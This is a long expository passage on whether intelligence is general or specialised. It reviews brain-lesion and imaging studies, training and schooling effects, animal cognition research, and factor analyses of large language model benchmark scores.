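Language is a more important case for theories of general intelligence, because many philosophers have thought that complex reasoning takes place in language. In 2016 Evelina Fedorenko and Rosemary Varley reviewed the evidence from people with global aphasia, who can barely produce or understand language. Some of them could still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and work out what someone else was thinking. In one of Varley's studies, three men with severe aphasia struggled to use grammar to work out who had done what to whom in a sentence, but they could still solve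 sums in which brackets changed the order of calculation. In a 2024 article, Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson concluded that language is mainly a tool for communication and that thought doesn't require it.

Brain scans mostly support the same conclusion. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood flow to show which regions become more active during a task. According to *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, language regions respond to speech, writing and sign language but not to mental arithmetic, music or computer programming. In the paper's own experiments, however, language regions were active when healthy people judged whether events in pictures were plausible, yet two people with global aphasia did almost as well at this as people without brain damage. A region can therefore be active during a task that people can do without it.

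This also limits what we can conclude from *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* (Hino, Umejima and colleagues, 2025), which argues that linguistic processes are critically involved in conscious thought. The researchers scanned native users of Japanese Sign Language during reasoning puzzles and signed stories. These scans can show that reasoning and language activate some of the same regions, but patients provide better evidence about whether reasoning needs language.

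Most people in these aphasia studies had used language for decades before their injuries, so their cases don't show that someone who never had a language could learn to reason equally well.

### The multiple-demand network

Some brain regions become more active during almost any difficult task. The neuroscientist John Duncan named them the multiple-demand network. Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, used scans of 449 people to find areas that responded to three different kinds of mental demand. The map they used divides each half of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) into 180 areas, and they identified ten in each half. *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network* describes another 17 areas in each half that respond to all three demands more weakly.

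The core areas are spread across the frontal lobes (behind the forehead), the parietal lobes (towards the top and back of the head) and the insula (a fold of cortex between them). They are strongly connected. Duncan's group thinks these areas bring together the facts, rules and goals that matter for the current task. If so, Fodor was right that central thought draws on many kinds of information, but probably wrong that it has no distinct location in the brain.

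Scans can't show whether intelligence depends on this network, so researchers have studied people with damage to it. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence* (2018), Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 patients whose injuries were at least two years old. They used scans of healthy people to map the multiple-demand and language networks, then measured how much of each patient's damage fell within each network. They estimated each patient's loss of fluid intelligence by comparing current puzzle scores with the scores expected from the patient's age and estimated IQ before the injury.

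Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lost more fluid intelligence (a correlation of −0.30), but damage to the language network didn't predict this loss (0.04). In another test, patients named as many words as they could that began with a given letter. After the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence, damage to the language network predicted worse scores on this test (−0.28), while damage to the multiple-demand network did not.

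This is reasonable evidence that the two networks have different functions, but a correlation of −0.30 explains only about 9 per cent of the differences in loss between patients. Some of the rest must be error, since nobody had tested these patients' fluid intelligence before their injuries. The study also excluded people with obvious aphasia, so it provides little evidence about severe damage to language regions. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, found a stronger correlation with damage to the multiple-demand network in 32 patients (−0.53), which fell to −0.39 when they counted only patients new to this research.

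A larger study, *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues, 2010), calculated a general factor, *g*, from many tests given to 241 patients with brain damage. Low scores on this factor were associated with damage to a limited set of frontal and parietal regions and the connections between them. Ralph Adolphs, one of the researchers, told Caltech that general intelligence could instead have turned out to depend on how well the whole brain works rather than on specific areas.

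### Disagreement about the location of general intelligence

Doctors have long known that people with frontal damage can have normal IQs, which is surprising if the frontal lobes are important to intelligence. *Binet's Error* sets out Duncan's explanation that many IQ tests partly measure crystallised knowledge, such as vocabulary, which often survives the injury. The damage impairs the ability to set goals and act on them. In one of Duncan's experiments, people watched pairs of letters and digits and had to read out only the letters on one side, switching sides when they saw a cue. Patients with frontal damage could understand and remember this instruction but still fail to follow it.

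Researchers disagree more seriously about which regions matter. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) gave 227 patients and 165 healthy people a test that involved choosing the missing piece of a pattern. Healthy people averaged 8.7 out of 12. Patients with damage outside the frontal lobes did about as well, at 8.1, but those with damage to the left frontal lobe averaged 7.7 and those with damage to the right averaged 6.5. Neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the multiple-demand network made a significant difference. *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (2025), from the same group, also links reasoning to the right frontal lobe.

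Cipolotti and colleagues point out that only nine of the 80 patients in an earlier analysis by Woolgar's group had damage confined to the parietal lobes. The correlation among those nine was strong, at −0.65, but Cipolotti's group found almost none among its own 20 parietal patients. This is a good reason to doubt that the parietal part of the network is essential.

Their evidence against the network as a whole is weaker. Of the 176 patients with usable scans, 153 had some damage to the network, which left only 23 without any for comparison. The researchers also measured damage as the percentage of each patient's injury that lay inside the network. A tiny injury entirely within the network would therefore score higher than a large one that destroyed much more of the network but also spread beyond it. Woolgar's group used the volume of damage, which better measures how much of the network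 a patient has lost.

The largest recent study, *Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026), points to yet another part of the brain. In 473 patients, it linked low *g* mainly to damage towards the back of the brain's left side and to the connections beneath that area.

| Study | Patients | What the tests measured | Damage linked to low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gläscher and colleagues | 241 | *g* | Frontal and parietal regions and their connections |
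| Woolgar and colleagues | 80 | Fluid intelligence | Multiple-demand network |
| Smith and colleagues | 32 | Fluid intelligence | Multiple-demand network |
| Cipolotti and colleagues | 227 | Completing patterns | Frontal lobes, especially the right |
| Sozer and colleagues | 473 | *g* | Left side, towards the back, and its connections |

The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement. The studies of *g* used many language tests, and most people's language regions are in the left hemisphere. Sozer and colleagues note that their battery had about as many visual tests as verbal ones, but accept that they haven't explained why *g* appeared on the left. Until someone does, it is hard to argue that all these studies found the same general resource.

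An injury can also affect many abilities without damaging a general resource. *Beyond one-to-one mappings*, a 2026 study of people with slow-growing brain tumours, found that mental impairments depended mainly on damage to the connections between brain regions, especially those that serve several kinds of thinking. Cutting one such connection could affect both memory and language. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (2026), a study of nearly 39,000 people, also found links between *g* and many of the brain's connections, though even the strongest had an effect size of only about 0.3.

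### How shared and specialised regions work together

A shared network and specialised ones can easily coexist in one brain, because most tasks need both. Someone solving a crossword clue needs language regions to understand the words. They also need to keep the number of letters in mind, reject answers that don't fit and remember which clue they are working on. The multiple-demand network seems to help with this kind of control. A mental rotation puzzle needs similar control but uses visual regions instead of language regions. This resembles process overlap theory, in which test scores correlate because many tests use the same executive processes.

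The anatomy fits this account. General and specialised regions are often next to each other. *Precise Topology of Adjacent Domain-General and Sensory-Biased Regions in the Human Brain* describes this for regions that favour one of the senses. In a study by Mione, Prins and colleagues (2026), *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque*, people used eye movements to find their way through a maze on a screen. Choosing a route activated the multiple-demand network more than following a marked one did, and it also activated nearby regions involved in visual attention. Other tasks activate a slightly different combination of shared and specialised regions.

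As a result, the same low score can have different causes. Sozer and colleagues describe two patients who did badly on tests of visual and spatial ability. One had damage on the right side of the brain and average *g*, so the problem was specific to visual and spatial tasks. The other had damage on the left and low *g*, and did badly because of a more general impairment. When the researchers separated *g* from the specific abilities in all 473 patients, the brain maps for those abilities became less alike. Some of this change may come from their statistical model, which requires the specific abilities to be uncorrelated with *g*, but adjusting for age or injury size didn't have the same effect.

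The multiple-demand network doesn't account for everything people need in daily life. Smith and colleagues asked patients to imagine a job interview at a hotel, where they had nine minutes to divide between three sorting tasks. The study also included short stories about everyday decisions and a test of switching between tasks. The patients had substantial difficulties, but neither lower fluid intelligence nor damage to the multiple-demand network explained them. Difficulty with one task also didn't strongly predict difficulty with another. The researchers suggest that realistic tasks have so many parts that they can go wrong in many different ways. If they are right, people need more than a general resource to be competent, even if that resource contributes to every task.

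### Training and schooling

Researchers can also test whether training one ability improves others. Giovanni Sala and colleagues combined the results of many earlier reviews in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019). Practice at remembering things for short periods improved performance on similar memory tests but had little or no benefit for reasoning, language or other distant abilities. Training through video games, music and chess did equally little for distant abilities. After the researchers adjusted for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive findings, the average benefit to distant abilities was zero.

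This is strong evidence that the mind, unlike a muscle, does not get stronger with just any exercise. It is weaker evidence against a general cause of intelligence, because practice might leave that cause unchanged, just as a better chess program doesn't make a phone's processor faster. The result also poses a problem for mutualism, but a few weeks of training may be too short to test a theory about childhood development.

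Schooling has a much larger effect. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 142 estimates from studies of more than 600,000 people. They found that each extra year of education raised IQ by about 1 to 5 points, according to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*. IQ is usually scaled to have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 15 points, so 5 points is a third of a standard deviation.

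*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* explains that the estimates depend on the stage of education:

| Extra year of education | Estimated gain in IQ |
|---|---|
| Starting school a year earlier | 5.23 points |
| A longer period of basic schooling | 2.06 points |
| A year of higher education | 1.20 points |

The figure for starting school earlier comes from a natural experiment. Children born just before the school cut-off date start a year earlier than children born just after it, although they are almost the same age. Families can't easily choose which side of the date a child is born on, so comparing the two groups shows the effect of a year of school.

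Changes in the law allow a similar comparison for older children. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a study of over 100,000 men who took an IQ test when they entered military service at 19. Each extra year at school raised their scores by 3.7 points on average.

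The estimate for higher education is less reliable because people choose whether to go to university. Researchers try to account for this by comparing people who had the same IQ score when they were younger. But a single test measures ability imperfectly, so those who studied for longer may already have been more able. Once researchers allow for errors in that test, the estimated benefit of higher education gets smaller.

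None of these gains shows that schooling raises *g*. IQ is a total over many tests, so it can rise when someone improves on only a few of them. If schooling improved a general ability, all the scores should rise, with the largest rises on the tests that measure *g* best, whereas teaching particular skills would raise some scores and hardly change others. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* compared these possibilities in 1,091 people who took an intelligence test at age 11 and ten different tests at age 70. Education was linked to better performance on particular tests, but not to higher *g*. However, nobody had assigned these people to more or less schooling, so the links may partly reflect differences in health, wealth or interests.

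Schooling might still improve abilities it doesn't teach directly. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that knowledge can help people find better strategies for memory and reasoning tasks, and that lessons may strengthen memory and reasoning by placing heavy demands on them. But the gains can be explained without far transfer. A training course usually repeats a few tasks for some weeks, while a year at school includes hundreds of hours of reading, arithmetic, writing and tests, which could produce many separate improvements that add up to several IQ points.

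### Visual cortex in people born blind

In people who can see, the visual cortex, at the back of the brain, mainly processes signals from the eyes. Scans show that in people born blind, it becomes active when they read Braille or listen to sentences. In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt this region while people read by touch. People who had been blind from an early age made more mistakes, but sighted people did not. In 2000 Roy Hamilton and colleagues described a woman, blind from birth, who could no longer read Braille after strokes on both sides of her visual cortex, though her sense of touch was otherwise normal. So in some blind people, the region is necessary for reading by touch as well as active during it.

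Some people see this as evidence for a universal learning algorithm, a single learning process that the whole cortex uses. On this view, which the forum essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* defends, a region specialises in vision because it receives signals from the eyes, and would have learned something else from different signals. The findings do count against the idea that genes limit each region to one task, and they show that regions specialised in adults need not have been specialised from the start.

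However, a brain region could take on different work even if the whole cortex doesn't use one algorithm. Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in *Against Cortical Reorganisation* (2023) that many famous examples of plasticity involve abilities a region already had in a weaker form. The visual cortex may receive some information about touch and sound in everyone, and that information may become more important when nothing arrives from the eyes.

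Blind people's brains also keep some of the usual layout. In 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues asked people born blind to feel 3D-printed faces and other objects. A region close to where sighted people have their face area responded more to the faces than to the other objects. Visual experience can't explain that location, but the region's connections to other parts of the brain might. Genes could influence those connections even if the region then learned about faces from experience.

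Plasticity is also much more limited in adults. If any healthy region could easily take over from a damaged one, the patients studied by Woolgar and colleagues should have recovered their lost fluid intelligence, since they had all had at least two years to do so. Nor would some people still be unable to recognise faces decades after an injury. Even if the whole cortex learns in the same way, the skills it learns can become separate enough for an adult to lose one and keep the rest. That would make the human mind similar to the universally adaptable mind described earlier.

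## Do other animals have a general ability or a set of specialised ones?

Researchers can raise animals in the same conditions and compare species whose ancestors faced different problems, which they can't do with people. These studies can help answer two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether individuals of the same species differ along a single dimension, so that a monkey that is good at finding hidden food also tends to be good at telling quantities apart. The second is whether species differ in this way, so that macaques, say, do better than lemurs at nearly everything.

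Comparing individuals within a species could give a different answer from comparing species. If all macaques had exactly the same general ability, it would produce no correlations among their test scores, because they wouldn't differ in it. A thousand copies of one AI model have no general factor for the same reason. Macaques could still differ from lemurs in that ability. Poor health could also produce correlations among macaques by lowering some animals' scores on every test, even if each of the species' abilities had evolved separately.

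### Individuals of the same species

Much of the best-known work is on mice. Louis Matzel and colleagues have tested mice for more than twenty years on a battery of five tasks, each meant to involve a different kind of learning. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports that mice that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and that the first factor accounted for 38 to 43 per cent of the variation. Scores also correlated with measures of working memory, as they do in people. But *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 60 mice in which six cognitive measures split into three separate pairs.

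Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys. In one task, the monkey had to reach around a transparent barrier for a piece of cereal instead of reaching straight into it. In another, it saw food go behind one screen five times and then behind a different screen, and had to search in the new place. Every task correlated positively with a general factor, but the correlations ranged only from 0.25 to 0.54, so the factor explained 6 to 29 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the task.

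The researchers then used each monkey's estimated general ability to predict which of two monkeys would do better on a task, and were right 64.5 per cent of the time. Because they had estimated ability from the same scores, even random scores would give better than 50 per cent accuracy, but only about 2 per cent of 10,000 simulations with random scores did as well as the real data. The tamarins therefore probably have a weak general factor.

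Studies of dogs had mostly found several separate abilities until 2016, when Rosalind Arden and Mark Adams reported a general factor in border collies. In *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024) argue that most of the earlier studies could have missed a general factor because they never checked whether the separate abilities correlated with one another. They also criticise Arden and Adams for using only three tasks, one of them unreliable, and a single breed. Bognár and colleagues tested 129 dogs, some mixed-breed and the rest from 33 breeds, on seven tasks such as following a pointing hand and finding the open side of a box. They describe a hierarchy of abilities similar to the one Carroll found in people. But the dogs were 2 to 14 years old, and ageing affects many abilities at once, so age could explain some of the correlation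 between tasks.

Results for birds are the most mixed. Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons on four tasks: learning which pictures went together, remembering a picture for a short time, adjusting when the rewarded choice changed, and reacting quickly. The scores formed two components when all four tasks were analysed, but only one when the reaction-time task was left out, and the other three tasks all loaded positively on it. Leaving that task out was reasonable, because it could not separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move, and decision time is the part that correlates consistently with *g* in people. Still, the evidence for a single general ability in these pigeons depends on excluding that task.

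In 2018 Benjamin Ashton and colleagues reported that one component explained 64.6 per cent of the variation in wild Australian magpies' scores on four tasks. None of those tasks was social, so Blackburn and colleagues later gave magpies from the same population a social task, in which the bird watched a person hide some cheese, and three others, which involved learning a colour, remembering a place and choosing the larger amount of food. Among the 36 birds that completed all four, the first component explained 41 per cent of the variation. The social task contributed little to that component and mostly formed a second one.

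Blackburn and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that magpies have separate social and physical abilities. The evidence is very tentative. Researchers usually keep a component only if it explains more variation than one task would alone, and the second component passed that threshold by less than 2 per cent. No two tasks correlated significantly. There was also only one social task, and it required the bird to remember a place as well.

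Analysis of song sparrows' scores also produced two factors, and some tasks did not load on the first. Flaim and Blaisdell suggest this may be because the sparrows' scores were inconsistent from year to year.

The clearest negative result comes from Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*. They tested 143 wild mice in South Africa and found no significant correlations between tasks. The first component explained only 20.4 per cent of the variation and did not predict which mice survived the dry season, but some separate skills did. Mice that quickly escaped from a box or found a way around a transparent barrier tended to live longer, while mice that were good at opening lids to get food tended to die sooner.

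Two problems make these findings less decisive. On the escape task, 122 of the 135 mice got the best possible score, so scores varied too little to correlate strongly with anything. The links with survival were only just statistically significant, and the researchers tested for many such links, so some may be due to chance.

### The size of the correlations

*How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, 2020) combined 555 correlations between pairs of abilities and found an average of 0.185, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.087 to 0.287. Scores on one task therefore explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in scores on another. Poirier calls this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

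Many animal studies report a first component of around 40 per cent, similar to the human figure, despite weak correlations between tasks, because animal test batteries are short and this raises the first component's share. If every pair of tasks correlates at 0.185, the first component explains 46 per cent of the variation in three tasks and 39 per cent in four, but only 27 per cent in ten.

The table below allows for this, using the formula from the discussion of human tests. Its last column gives the highest average correlation compatible with each first component. The table includes a 1997 study of rhesus monkeys by James Herndon and colleagues, and *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a 2022 study of southern pied babblers, a Kalahari bird, by Soravia, Ashton and colleagues.

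| Animals | Number of measures | First component | Share if the measures were unrelated | Highest average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (typical) | 10 | 40–60% | 10% | 0.33–0.56 |
| Laboratory mice | 5 | 38–43% | 20% | 0.23–0.29 |
| Rhesus monkeys | 6 | 48% | 17% | 0.38 |
| Magpies, 2018 | 4 | 65% | 25% | 0.53 |
| Magpies, 2024 | 4 | 41% | 25% | 0.22 |
| Pied babblers | 3 | 60% | 33% | 0.39 |
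| Wild striped mice | 6 | 20% | 17% | 0.04 |

Adjusted for the number of tasks in the battery, the figures for most of these animals fall below the typical human range or near the bottom of it. The true figures are probably lower still, because in a small sample some tasks will correlate by chance, which inflates the first component. The two magpie results also differ greatly, although they come from the same population.

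### Problems of measurement

Weak correlations between tests could mean that animals' abilities are largely separate, or just that the tests are unreliable. *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, a meta-analysis of 44 studies of 25 species, looked at how consistently individual animals perform, either on the same task at different times or on different tasks meant to measure the same ability. Average repeatability was between 0.15 and 0.28, where 1 is perfect consistency.

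If two tests each have a repeatability of 0.28, we should expect their scores to correlate at no more than 0.28, even if both measure the same ability. By that standard, Poirier's average of 0.185 is not small. The two figures come from different collections of studies, so dividing one by the other would not reliably estimate the true correlation. Even so, the weak correlations don't show that animals have no general ability.

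In *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, Van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) gave nine tasks to 31 pheasant chicks raised in identical conditions. In two of the tasks, which differed only in the colours used, the chick had to learn that one colour marked a hidden mealworm and another did not. Scores on these two tasks correlated at −0.07. In two further tasks the rewarded colour switched, and scores on those correlated at 0.13. If a test can't predict how a bird will do on a near copy, its failure to predict other abilities is very weak evidence against a general ability.

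The pheasant results also depended on the choice of tasks. With all nine tasks, van Horik and colleagues found no general factor beyond what chance would produce. When they tried all 84 possible sets of six tasks, fourteen gave a statistically significant factor, which explained between 29 and 36 per cent of the variation. A team that had used only one of those fourteen sets could have reported general intelligence in pheasants.

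Sometimes animals may not be using the ability a task is meant to test. Blackburn and colleagues tested whether magpies could remember which of eight wells contained food. The birds searched no better than chance after 24 or 48 hours and beat chance only after 72, but the researchers included the scores from all three trials in their analysis. Soravia and colleagues dropped a similar task from their study because the babblers seemed to be searching at random.

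A reliable general factor may still reflect a fairly narrow ability. The babblers had to learn which of two shades marked the food, then learn the opposite rule, and then reach food behind a transparent barrier without pecking at the barrier. In all three tasks, the score was the number of attempts a bird needed to get six right in a row. Soravia and colleagues acknowledge that such a factor could reflect associative learning instead of intelligence in the human sense. Critics similarly think that most tasks in mouse test batteries depend on spatial ability.

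Flaim and Blaisdell partly defend these simple tasks. An early study found no relation between children's IQ and how well they learned which picture earned a reward, though harder tasks, such as learning arbitrary pairs of words, do correlate with *g* in people. But an animal that has never seen a touchscreen or a coloured lid has to work out which features of a strange situation matter, which may be much harder than the experimenter realises. This is plausible, but it means that the same task can measure different things in different species, so a general factor in mice need not be the same as a general factor in people.

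Motivation is another possible cause of the correlations. A researcher can ask a person to try hard, but usually has to tempt an animal with food, so a hungry animal may do better on every task. Bold animals may also approach unfamiliar equipment more readily. Only 31 of van Horik's 200 pheasants completed every trial, and those 31 may not have been typical. The better studies check for such effects. Blackburn and colleagues recorded the magpies' weight, how well they had been feeding and how quickly they approached each task. None of these predicted their scores, though they are only indirect signs of how much a bird wanted the cheese reward.

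Age can have the same effect as motivation. Herndon and colleagues studied mental decline in old monkeys, and that decline probably contributed to the correlations they found. Flaim and Blaisdell report that age influenced their results with pigeons, which were between 1 and 18 years old.

### Differences between species

The evidence for a general dimension is stronger when researchers compare species. In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) used published reports of behaviour instead of laboratory tests. They searched more than 4,000 articles, published over 75 years, for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools or extracting hidden food, and took data on deception from an existing collection. They then adjusted each species' totals for how much scientists had studied it, since a well-studied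 species will have more reports of all these behaviours.

Across 62 species, all ten correlations between these five measures were positive, ranging from 0.51 to 0.74. A single component explained 65 per cent of the variation. It also accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in how well different primates did in laboratory tests.

Reader and colleagues got equivalent results when they repeated the analysis without the great apes, in which scientists may report more clever behaviour because they expect to find it. They also corrected for shared ancestry, because if two kinds of macaque inherited the same abilities from a common ancestor, counting both would count one evolutionary change twice. After this correction, the component still explained 53 per cent of the variation. They estimate that high general ability evolved separately at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and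 apes.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that primate abilities evolve independently, but they don't show that the abilities share a mechanism. Even if tool use and social learning depend on entirely separate modules, evolution could improve both in the same species, because tool use may be more valuable to animals that can copy one another's techniques. Larger brains might also bring better eyesight or more precise movement, which would help with nearly everything on the list. Reader and colleagues accept that separate modules could have evolved together, and suspect that primates have both general processes and specialised ones.

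Experiments that test several species directly have given more support to specialised abilities. *A Modular Mind?* (2012) describes an experiment in which Schmitt and colleagues gave long-tailed macaques and olive baboons the same physical and social tasks. The two species differed only on particular kinds of task. But two species are too few to tell us much about primates in general, and Reader's 62 species could differ mainly along one dimension even if some pairs do not.

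Direct comparisons between species are also difficult, because a species may fail when the equipment, the reward or the way the researcher presents the problem doesn't suit it. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, accept that the mental abilities of non-human vertebrates differ in degree but argue that they don't differ in kind. They attribute apparent differences in kind to a failure to allow for such testing conditions.

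### Apes and children

In the best-known comparison with humans, Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave a large set of tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged about two and a half. The physical tasks tested the ability to keep track of where things were, compare quantities and understand causes. The social tasks tested communication, learning from others and understanding what others had in mind. According to the summary in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did much better than both kinds of ape on the social ones.

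If humans had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead on both the physical and the social tests. Herrmann and colleagues proposed the cultural intelligence hypothesis, that humans evolved special social skills for learning from the people around them. Human adults are also far better than chimpanzees at physical problems, but on this hypothesis much of that advantage comes later, as children use their social skills to learn language, counting and the use of tools. A head start in one kind of ability could then grow into broad competence, much as abilities help one another to develop in the mutualism model.

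The comparison has weaknesses. The experimenters were human, so the apes, unlike the children, had to interpret another species' gestures. The chimpanzees were also about ten years old on average. They did as well as toddlers on the physical tasks, but that doesn't show that the two species would do equally well at every age.

In 2010, Herrmann and colleagues used the same data to look at differences between individuals. The chimpanzees' scores fell into two groups, one for spatial tasks and one that combined the other physical tasks with the social ones. The children's scores fell into separate groups for spatial, physical and social tasks. So physical and social skills went together among chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees lagged behind children in only one of them. Inferring the structure of a chimpanzee's mind from the gap between species would have wrongly separated these skills.

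It is unclear whether the split between physical and social skills extends beyond primates. Eight hand-raised ravens did about as well on adapted social tasks as on physical ones. A sample this small provides little evidence on whether ravens that do well on one kind of task also tend to do well on the other.

### Specialised abilities

Some animals are far better at one thing than their general ability would suggest. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, buries thousands of seeds in autumn and finds many of them months later. In 1995 Deborah Olson and colleagues compared nutcrackers with three related species that depend less on stored food. The nutcrackers were best at remembering locations on a screen but had no such advantage at remembering colours. Food-storing birds also tend to have an unusually large hippocampus, a part of the brain important for spatial memory.

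Specialisation can occur within a species too. Female brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests, which they first have to find. Soravia and colleagues cite evidence that females remember locations over a large area better than males do. A difference in general ability would not explain this, since it would presumably affect other kinds of memory as well.

Even learning is partly specialised. In a 1966 experiment, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while a light flashed and a noise sounded. Rats that later became ill avoided the flavour but not the light and noise. Rats that received electric shocks avoided the light and noise but not the flavour. Both groups had met the same cues, so a completely general learning process should have connected either cue with either outcome. The rats seem to have started with a tendency to link flavours with sickness,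 and sights and sounds with pain.

A specialised ability doesn't rule out a general factor. North Island robins store food, and researchers have found a general factor in their test performance that includes spatial tasks. The robins' spatial memory may be adapted to finding food and still vary with whatever affects their other abilities.

### Can general ability produce modules?

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, try to fit both kinds of evidence into one account. They conclude that studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence, but they want further tests of whether the statistical factor reflects it, especially in primates. They also find it puzzling that general intelligence evolved, because learning by trial and error is slow and can be dangerous, and a specialised system that already contains the answer would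 seem a better option.

Their solution is a broader version of the cultural intelligence hypothesis. A young animal that grows up among skilled adults can watch what they eat and how they open it, so it acquires more useful skills with the same ability to learn. Evolution should then favour better learning in species whose young have good teachers or examples to copy. Herrmann and colleagues emphasised social skills peculiar to humans, but this version applies to many species and predicts that learning improves in general.

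Burkart and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of modules. Primary modules develop more or less automatically and have fixed content. Secondary modules begin as skills that an animal learns with effort and become fast and automatic with practice, so their content depends on what the animal learns.

Human reading is a good example of the second kind. It is quick and hard to suppress, and a stroke can destroy it while leaving speech intact. By the usual tests it is a module, but writing is only a few thousand years old, too recent for humans to have evolved a specialised system for reading. An ability that now behaves like a module therefore didn't necessarily evolve as one.

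The journal published 28 commentaries with the article, many of them critical. Several questioned the evidence, and some argued that a set of positive correlations does not demonstrate a general ability. Thomson made the same argument about human tests a century earlier. It is stronger for animals because their correlations are weaker and their tests are more alike. Burkart and colleagues partly concede the point by asking for better validation.

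Other commentators noted that species might differ in general ability, which researchers often write as a capital *G*, even if individuals within each species have no meaningful *g*. An earlier comparison of primate groups gives this some support. A general factor correctly predicted which of two groups would do better on a task 85 per cent of the time, compared with 64.5 per cent for individual tamarins. But a group's average contains much less random error than one monkey's score, which may explain part of the gap.

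The cultural explanation also met the objection that its supporters need negative results. If general ability evolved because young animals could learn from others, species with little opportunity to do so should have less of it. Without such cases, finding general ability in yet another sociable species does little to confirm the hypothesis. The demand is fair but hard to meet, because such noisy tests make it difficult to show that an animal lacks general ability.

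Some commentators rejected the choice between general and specialised minds. Banerjee and colleagues had already rejected it in their study of tamarins, arguing that a general factor describes differences between individuals, not the parts of a mind. For example, a general factor could appear even among monkeys with fully modular minds if some had healthier nerve cells than others.

The correlations can therefore exclude only fairly extreme positions. Primate abilities have not evolved independently of one another, which rules out the strictest version of massive modularity. One general ability also cannot explain why nutcrackers excel at remembering places but not colours, or why rats learn some connections much more readily than others. Between these extremes, a mind made of many modules and a mind with a strong general learner can produce the same scores. Experiments could better distinguish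 the two, for example by altering one brain system in a pigeon or a mouse and measuring which abilities change. Flaim and Blaisdell chose pigeon tasks partly because researchers already know something about the brain regions involved, but most studies of general intelligence in animals have so far only compared scores.

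## Do AI systems show a general factor, and does training one skill improve others?

Researchers can copy an AI model exactly, train only one copy on mathematics, and then compare the two on other subjects, which they can't do with a person or an animal. But much of the research on general ability in AI still uses Spearman's method of comparing scores.

These studies use AI models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, such as school arithmetic problems or short programming exercises. The models are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. A researcher makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, calculates how closely the columns correlate, and extracts a general factor in the usual way.

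### A very large general factor

In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* reports that they found strong positive correlations between benchmark scores and a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. They preferred to call this factor general achievement, because the benchmarks seemed to measure crystallised knowledge, with little sign of fluid reasoning.

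Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76. In people, a single factor usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in a battery of ten tests.

*The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, found an even larger factor in a much smaller sample. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but more than half of the scores were missing, and only 19 models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks. These cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explains 90 per cent of the variance (4.50 out of 5). By the formula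 used earlier for human tests, five benchmarks need an average correlation of about 0.88 to produce a share that large.

Krakauer then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis without the science benchmark, which fewer models had taken. The general factor seemed to strengthen and then weaken:

| Models | Number of models | Number of benchmarks | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
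| All with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Released 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 4 | 79% |
| Released March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Released April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | 80% |
| Released from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the newest models had begun to specialise, some in long chains of reasoning and others in recalling facts. He may be right, but the last row provides little evidence for this. Even if four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would explain roughly 60 per cent of the variance, because so few models can differ in only a few ways. Krakauer accepts that the figure for this period is only descriptive. His statistical tests never confirmed a second factor in any group of models large enough to test.

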